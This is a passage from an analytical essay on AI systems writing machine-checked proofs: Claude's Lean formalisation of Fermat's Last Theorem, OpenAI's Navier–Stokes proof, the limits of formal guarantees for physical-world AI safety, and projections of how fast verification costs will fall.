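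Traytel could not have supplied the mathematical ideas, so this is good evidence that models can divide up a proof and manage a project for weeks. However, the task was easier than verifying a new program because the paper already contained a proof for Claude to follow, and Traytel had picked the paper partly because that proof was short. The result is also hard to judge, because the main theorem has a complicated statement and Traytel, who learned what relative arbitrage is from the paper's first sentence, is poorly placed to say whether the Isabelle version means the same thing.

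Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a much larger job. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof is 129 pages long. SiliconANGLE reports that mathematicians had expected the formalisation to take several years. It also reports that several dozen agents generated 6 billion tokens. That is about 460 tokens for every line of the finished proof, far more than a line of Lean contains, so most of the output must have been reasoning, planning or failed attempts.

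The first attempt failed, but the second worked after the researchers gave Claude Prove2Me, an open-source tool that helps agents decide what to do next in a long job. So the first attempt failed at least partly because of poor planning, and a general tool fixed that without anyone directing the agents step by step.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. It released a Lean version on the same day. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares the work with an old estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. Cook, a mathematical consultant, supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate the 166-page paper would need

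166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 person-hours

and OpenAI's system took 17 hours. Cook concludes that the cost fell by four orders of magnitude.

The calculation shows a very large gain in speed but leaves out the cost of computing. It divides hours of human labour by elapsed hours, during which many agents may have been running. The factor of 20 is also a guess, and without it the ratio falls from about 7,800 to about 390.

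Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen object that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. In one lemma, the paper controls *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. They point out that the corresponding Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, which makes it a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, so the weaker lemma was evidently enough. OpenAI's system therefore did more than transcribe the paper, because it found arguments that worked where it departed from the written proof.

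In a smaller example from the same article, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and proved the claim from those. Such a repair is a serious problem for mathematicians who want to know whether a written proof is sound, but it is useful for someone verifying software, because programmers' explanations of why their code works are often only roughly right. The repair was possible only because the claim was true.

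### Does success in mathematics carry over?

The clearest difference between the two fields is the size of the statement being proved. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and any mathematician can say whether a formal version looks right. The main theorem about xv6 depends on more than 25,000 lines of definitions and processor description, and a mistake in any of them could make the proof misleading. Mathematical results are therefore strong evidence about how well AI can find proofs, invent lemmas and manage a project, but much weaker evidence about how well it can build formal models and write specifications.

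Software proofs also need fewer deep ideas and more lines per idea. For example, simple C loops generate long goals to prove. Software proofs can still be difficult because a program's invariants often depend on one another, as seL4's did. Length no longer seems to be a serious barrier, since the Fermat proof is about ten times as long as the Rocq proof of xv6.

A third difference is that mathematicians share definitions of numbers, functions and limits, while a software project usually has its own definitions and lemmas for its data structures. The shared definitions appear many times in models' training data, and Traytel could direct Claude to an existing archive. A project's definitions and lemmas may appear nowhere else, so an agent has to learn them from the project's files. Kan and colleagues' results suggest that agents can do this when they have a library as mature as Iris. A company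 verifying its first program has no such library, so the agent or an engineer must build one.

Cook thinks checking security policies, smart contracts or critical algorithms is easier than formalising mathematical research. Codex's proof of the Safe wallet supports this for smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that run on an exactly defined machine. The claim does not extend to Linux device drivers, because their correct behaviour depends on thousands of hardware products with manuals of varying quality.

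### From programs to the physical world

AI safety researchers want proofs about the physical world as well as about programs. Dalrymple's gatekeeper, for example, is supposed to limit the harm that an AI system could do while running a power grid, and Tegmark and Omohundro hoped for machines that provably cannot make dangerous DNA. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs cannot provide such guarantees, because a proof covers only a system of symbols and nobody has an exact symbolic description of the physical world.

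One of the essay's examples is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover whether the landing would succeed or whether the computer would short-circuit. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

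Dickson also says that most advocates hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero. This is unfair to Dalrymple, one of whose example specifications allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. The more important question is what such a number means. Let *p* be the proved limit on the chance of harm if the world behaves as the formal model describes, and let *q* be the chance that it does not. If harm might follow whenever the model fails, all that anyone can conclude is

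chance of harm ≤ (1 − *q*)*p* + *q*

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *q* at 1 in 100, the limit is about 1 in 100. A better prover could reduce *p*, but the limit would hardly change. Only testing and measuring the real grid can reduce *q*. Engineers already do a lot of this, so a formal limit could be useful for power grids. It would still depend on their measurements, and the least reliable ones would matter most when an AI was looking for weaknesses in the model.

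The argument is hardest to settle for biology. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the starting data would also be difficult. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of one human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that rate would need over a million petabytes. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point and adds that biologists do not know what about 40% of RNA does.

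A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the advocates had proposed something narrower, such as synthesisers that cannot make "certain pathogens" and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Proving that such a synthesiser is safe would not require simulating the body. Its software would compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof that it never prints a match would resemble the proofs in earlier sections. The commenter is right that this is feasible. But the proof would not cover a dangerous virus missing from the list, which is what worries people most about highly capable AI. Dickson's objection therefore applies to the broad guarantee, though the narrow one would be useful against known threats.

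Even a narrow proof has to describe the customer's actual machine. Dickson asks how anyone could know that its circuits match those in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or hidden backdoor, and expects that users would need intensive, continuing physical inspections. Advocates propose sensors that erase a chip's secret keys when someone tampers with it, so that a machine that still holds its keys is probably intact. This would make inspection less frequent, but the guarantee would then depend on the sensor's physical reliability. Customers who use an AI system over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all.

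For a chatbot, the first difficulty is writing the specification. The Keystone project aims to prove that the software running a language model computes its arithmetic correctly and keeps customers' data separate, but that would not show that the model's answers are honest or safe. Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, and the developer cannot know whether a user will post an answer online or put it in a political speech. Misinformation has no agreed definition to formalise, and a proof would also need a model of the people who read it.

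Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not much with modelling, because experts had already spent something like millions of hours on the relevant science and adding more workers of human ability would not solve the problem. Only superintelligent AI might be enough, and by then it would be too late for the proofs to protect anyone. Supporters of the guaranteed safe AI programme concede many of the difficulties, but they think the slow uptake of formal methods in the past is a poor guide. They expect far more dangerous adversaries within a decade, and AI with much greater mathematical ability.

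Since then the supporters have been right about mathematics. The Fermat proof also counts against the idea that large numbers of roughly expert-level AI workers would change little, since several dozen agents did in 11 days what mathematicians had expected to take years. But that work required only reasoning from definitions people had already settled. Processors and published protocols are almost as easy to handle, because people designed them and wrote down the rules. Researchers must also collect data to model a virus or a crowd of voters, and an AI that reasons faster still has to wait for the experiments. ARIA's leading candidate for a demonstration, a verified firewall, largely avoids this problem because its inputs and rules are already digital.

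## How far can the fall in cost be projected?

AI-written proofs became cheaper during 2026, and Theorem, Anthropic's partner in verifying the 123 libraries, has projected the trend to the end of 2027. It estimates that verifying most of a large software collection would then cost about $134 million. The projection extrapolates fourteen months ahead from about four months of data. The evidence does not rule out slower trends, which would raise the cost to billions of dollars, though verifying a few widely shared libraries would probably still be affordable.

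### What has become cheaper

Tokens, money and speed can improve at different rates, and the 2026 figures cover all three. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reportedly needed about 40% fewer tokens than Opus 5 on half of a set of 36 small tasks. Agents that shared a workspace reportedly used 17% fewer tokens than agents working separately. If the two savings multiply, about half of the original tokens remain (0.6 × 0.83). But results on 18 small tasks may not carry over to long proofs, and a team can gain the saving from switching to a shared workspace only once.

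Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also reports that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Part of this saving comes from a price cut. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% below those of Opus 5. A 40% lower bill at 20% lower prices implies about 25% fewer tokens, since 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

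The price of rereading cached text fell further, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens. This matters for proofs because agents reread so much. The 171.8 billion cached tokens in the xv6 project would cost about $86,000 at Opus 5's price and $34,000 at Opus 5.5's, a difference due entirely to Anthropic's price cut.

Theorem reportedly found that verification speed doubled about every two months across seven models released from May to September 2026. Doubling the speed halves the cost only if an hour of proving costs the same as before. For example, running twice as many agents at once might halve the time without saving any money.

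Mathematics has a better record of what proofs cost in dollars. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, gave several systems ten problems, with 24 hours each and no human help. OpenAI's model had solved five problems for $117 in the previous test, or about $23 each, and this time it solved seven for $36, or about $5 each. The cost per solution for ProofCouncil, a system built around the same model, fell from about $457 to $210. The two tests used different problems, so easier questions may explain some of the drop.

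### From two months to the end of 2027

Theorem reportedly estimates that verifying OpenSSL would cost about $220,000, or roughly $14 for each of the nearly 16,000 packages that depend on it. The $14 is a share of the cost of verifying OpenSSL, not the cost of verifying a package, which could still contain its own bugs or call the library incorrectly.

The $134 million figure is for 95% of the machine code in the collection maintained for Nix, a system for building and installing software. How much such projections depend on the trend is easy to calculate. If *T* is the number of months it takes the cost to halve, the cost after *t* months is

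cost(*t*) = cost(0) × 2^(−*t*/*T*)

If *T* is two months, the cost halves seven times in the 14 months from October 2026 to December 2027, a 128-fold fall. The table assumes that both of Theorem's estimates are prices at the end of 2027 and already include that whole fall. It shows what the same work would cost if progress were slower.

| Months for the cost to halve | Fall over 14 months | OpenSSL | Per dependent package | 95% of the Nix machine code |
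|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128-fold | $220,000 | $14 | $134 million |
| 3.6 | 15-fold | $1.9 million | $119 | $1.2 billion |
| 4 | 11-fold | $2.5 million | $156 | $1.5 billion |
| 6 | 5-fold | $5.6 million | $349 | $3.4 billion |
| No further fall | None | $28 million | $1,760 | $17 billion |

The 3.6 months comes from METR, which reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the time horizon of AI models on largely software tasks doubles about that often. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The trend tracks capability rather than price, and a model that can handle a job twice as long might cost more or less per hour of human work replaced. Still, METR does not sell verification, and its trend covers a longer period,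 so 3.6 months is a more cautious starting point than two months.

Even on the two-month trend, the cost would be $134 million only if nearly all the proving happened at the end. If Theorem and others spread the work evenly over the 14 months, they would pay an average of 26 times the final price, or about $3.5 billion. Doing all the work in December 2027 would avoid the higher prices, but would require enormous computing capacity at once and enough people to review the patches.

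### Why the trend may not hold

The models span about four months, only enough time for two doublings at Theorem's rate, or a fourfold gain. Fourteen months is 3.5 times as long, so the projected gain is 4^3.5, or 128-fold. If speed had actually tripled over those four months, the same calculation would give 3^3.5, or about 47-fold, and if it had only doubled, about 11-fold. A modest error in the measured gain therefore produces a much larger error in the forecast.

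Theorem, which describes its business as building AI that verifies programs as well as it writes Python, also has an interest in the result. This doesn't make its measurements wrong, but Theorem chose which tasks to measure and which trend to extend. Its earlier *lf-lean* result, published in February 2026, shows why the choice of task matters. Models translated all 1,276 statements of the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translations were faithful. A tool derived each specification from the original text, so nobody had to write any.

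Models completed 97% of the statements on their own. Theorem's researchers solved six very hard ones by hand in about two person-days, and models then completed the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years for all of it, and so reports a 350-fold speed-up. That figure compares only human time and depends on Theorem's estimate. A textbook is also about as convenient a target as there is.

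All the human time in that project went on six statements, 0.5% of the total, and faster models would not have reduced it unless they could also solve those six. First Proof found a similar pattern in cost. ProofCouncil solved only two more problems than OpenAI's model alone but cost $1,852 more, or about $926 for each extra solution, compared with $5 for each of the others. Theorem's 95% target leaves out some of the hardest code, but costs could start to climb well before 95%.

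Anthropic and Theorem's 239 programs were relatively easy targets too. They were single-threaded RISC-V programs with all their libraries built in, while much of the Nix collection is for x86 and uses threads or loads libraries at run time. Leip calls x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V, and Zellic's project still combines AI models with expert human guidance. Once someone has built a good formal model of x86, many proofs can share it, so this difficulty would probably delay the trend more than stop it.

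The 239 theorems also concern only normal exit, so a trend in proving them doesn't show how quickly it is becoming cheaper to prove that a messaging app keeps messages secret. People have to read and approve thousands of lines of specification for that kind of theorem. Suppose this review accounts for 10% of a project's cost today and doesn't get cheaper. A 128-fold fall in the cost of proving would then reduce the total about 9-fold, and a 5-fold fall would reduce it 3.6-fold. For such projects, it matters less whether Theorem or a more cautious forecaster is right about models.

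Proof checking may also improve more slowly than proof search. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared historical records of discoveries and found that AI had sped up the discovery of security vulnerabilities and mathematical results. It found no comparable change in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, such as solving scheduling-type problems or training a small language model faster. Searching for proofs resembles mathematics, while making Rocq check a 600,000-line proof faster is closer to the efficiency problems. If checkers improve slowly, checking time would make up a growing share of the cost of each proof.

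Token prices could rise as well as fall. Providers set them and can lower them quickly, as the cuts to Opus 5.5's prices show. If prices rise, customers can't yet switch to freely downloadable models for the hardest proofs. In First Proof's October test, a system built on one such model, Kimi K3, solved none of the ten problems, at a cost of about $2,000. New models might also arrive more slowly. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as its first release since it called for "pacing the frontier", and a trend measured while companies release a new model every few weeks would not continue through a long pause.

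### What would the money buy?

The $134 million is small compared with losses from cybercrime, which the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded as $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024. Proofs at Theorem's price would pay for themselves by preventing 0.8% of one such year's losses. With a six-month halving time, they would have to prevent about 20%.

Most of those losses, however, came from investment scams and other fraud, in which victims are tricked into sending the money themselves. A proof that OpenSSL never crashes would not prevent such fraud. The relevant losses are those that begin with a software bug, which are much smaller in the FBI's figures, although companies don't report every attack.

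Preventing accidents adds to the benefit of verification. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $5 billion to the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft. The bug was a read past the end of an array, which a proof of memory safety would have ruled out. But CrowdStrike's driver is private Windows software, so a project to verify the Nix collection would not have included it. The most expensive failures may be in code that no public project covers.

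Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* concludes that, for most software, proving a system correct is not cheaper than living with the uncertainty. Nethermind sells machine-checked proofs for cryptographic systems, so it has little reason to understate their value. The conclusion applies to today's economics and would weaken if prices fell even 15-fold.

The age of a codebase matters too. Curl, a library for transferring data over the internet, has been tested for decades and had 23 published vulnerabilities in 2023 and 18 in 2024, which is low for such widely used software. AI bug finders have since shown that old code contains many more bugs than people had found, so past vulnerability counts probably understate what a proof would prevent.

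A fast-falling price also gives buyers a reason to wait. If the cost halves every two months, it drops 29% in one month, so delaying a $220,000 proof by a month saves about $64,000. Buying now makes financial sense only if the company expects bugs to cost it more than that during that month. If the cost halves every six months, a month's delay saves about $24,000. Buyers who believe Theorem's projection may therefore wait longest, unless someone pays for the proofs for everyone.

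*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests where such a funder might start. It describes verifying projects of more than a million lines as a high-risk bet on better AI, and verifying widely used codebases below 200,000 lines as less risky when the funder has a concrete plan for adoption. The table supports starting with the smaller codebases. On the six-month trend, verifying OpenSSL would cost $5.6 million, which a single large company could afford, while verifying the Nix collection would cost $3.4 billion, which would need a government or a group of companies.

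### Would it be cheaper to let AI find the bugs?

A funder could instead pay models to find and fix as many bugs as possible. *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?* roughly estimates the cost of doing this for the open-source software behind the internet. The median is $1.9 billion, with a 5% chance of less than $31 million and a 5% chance of more than $168 billion. Theorem's $134 million is within that range, which is too wide to show whether patching or proving is cheaper. The essay also predicts that patching will be hard on maintainers, work less well than people think, and struggle to find willing funders. Verification has some of the same problems, since Claude's proofs also produced patches for maintainers to review.

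Finding and fixing bugs lowers the value of a proof by leaving fewer bugs for it to exclude. But attackers can use the same models, which makes them more likely to find any bug that remains. In an invented example, a library has 100 serious bugs, and attackers have a 1% chance of finding each one in a year, so they can expect to find one. Then both sides get better models. The defenders remove 80 of the bugs, but attackers now have a 10% chance of finding each of the other 20, so they can expect to find two. A proof that excludes all of these bugs is now twice as valuable. If the defenders had removed 95, attackers could expect to find only half a bug a year, and the proof would be worth half as much as it was before the models improved.

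The outcome depends on what share of bugs a search misses, and there is little evidence on this. Sun and colleagues compared two AI bug finders on VibeOS. One found 20 real bugs and the other found 21, but they identified only four of the same faulty functions. If the searches were independent and each bug were in a different function, there would be about 20 × 21 / 4 = 105 bugs in total, of which the two tools found 37. This estimate is probably too high, because the tools look for different kinds of bug, but it suggests that two searches together can still miss most bugs. Chaudhuri and colleagues likewise argue that bug finding has inherent limits even with advanced AI.

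Theorem has also worked on making testing much stronger. Its site describes fractional proof decomposition, which combines random testing with some of the reasoning used in proofs. With ordinary random testing, finding a bug that appears on one input in a million takes about a thousand times as much computing as one that appears on one in a thousand. Theorem reports that the computing its method needs grows only with the logarithm of a bug's rarity, so the rarer bug would take about twice as much. If this works on ordinary software, developers could get much of a proof's assurance without a full proof.

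Galois hopes that proofs could end the race to patch the next vulnerability, and its case is strongest for code that rarely changes. Whenever a better model appears, defenders have to search the same code for vulnerabilities again, because attackers will. A finished proof stays valid when models improve, though someone has to repair it when the code changes. For a stable library that thousands of programs share, a proof may therefore be cheaper over several years even if it costs more at first. A web application that changes every day would need both repeated searches and repeated proof repairs, and for most of its code the searches will probably be better value.
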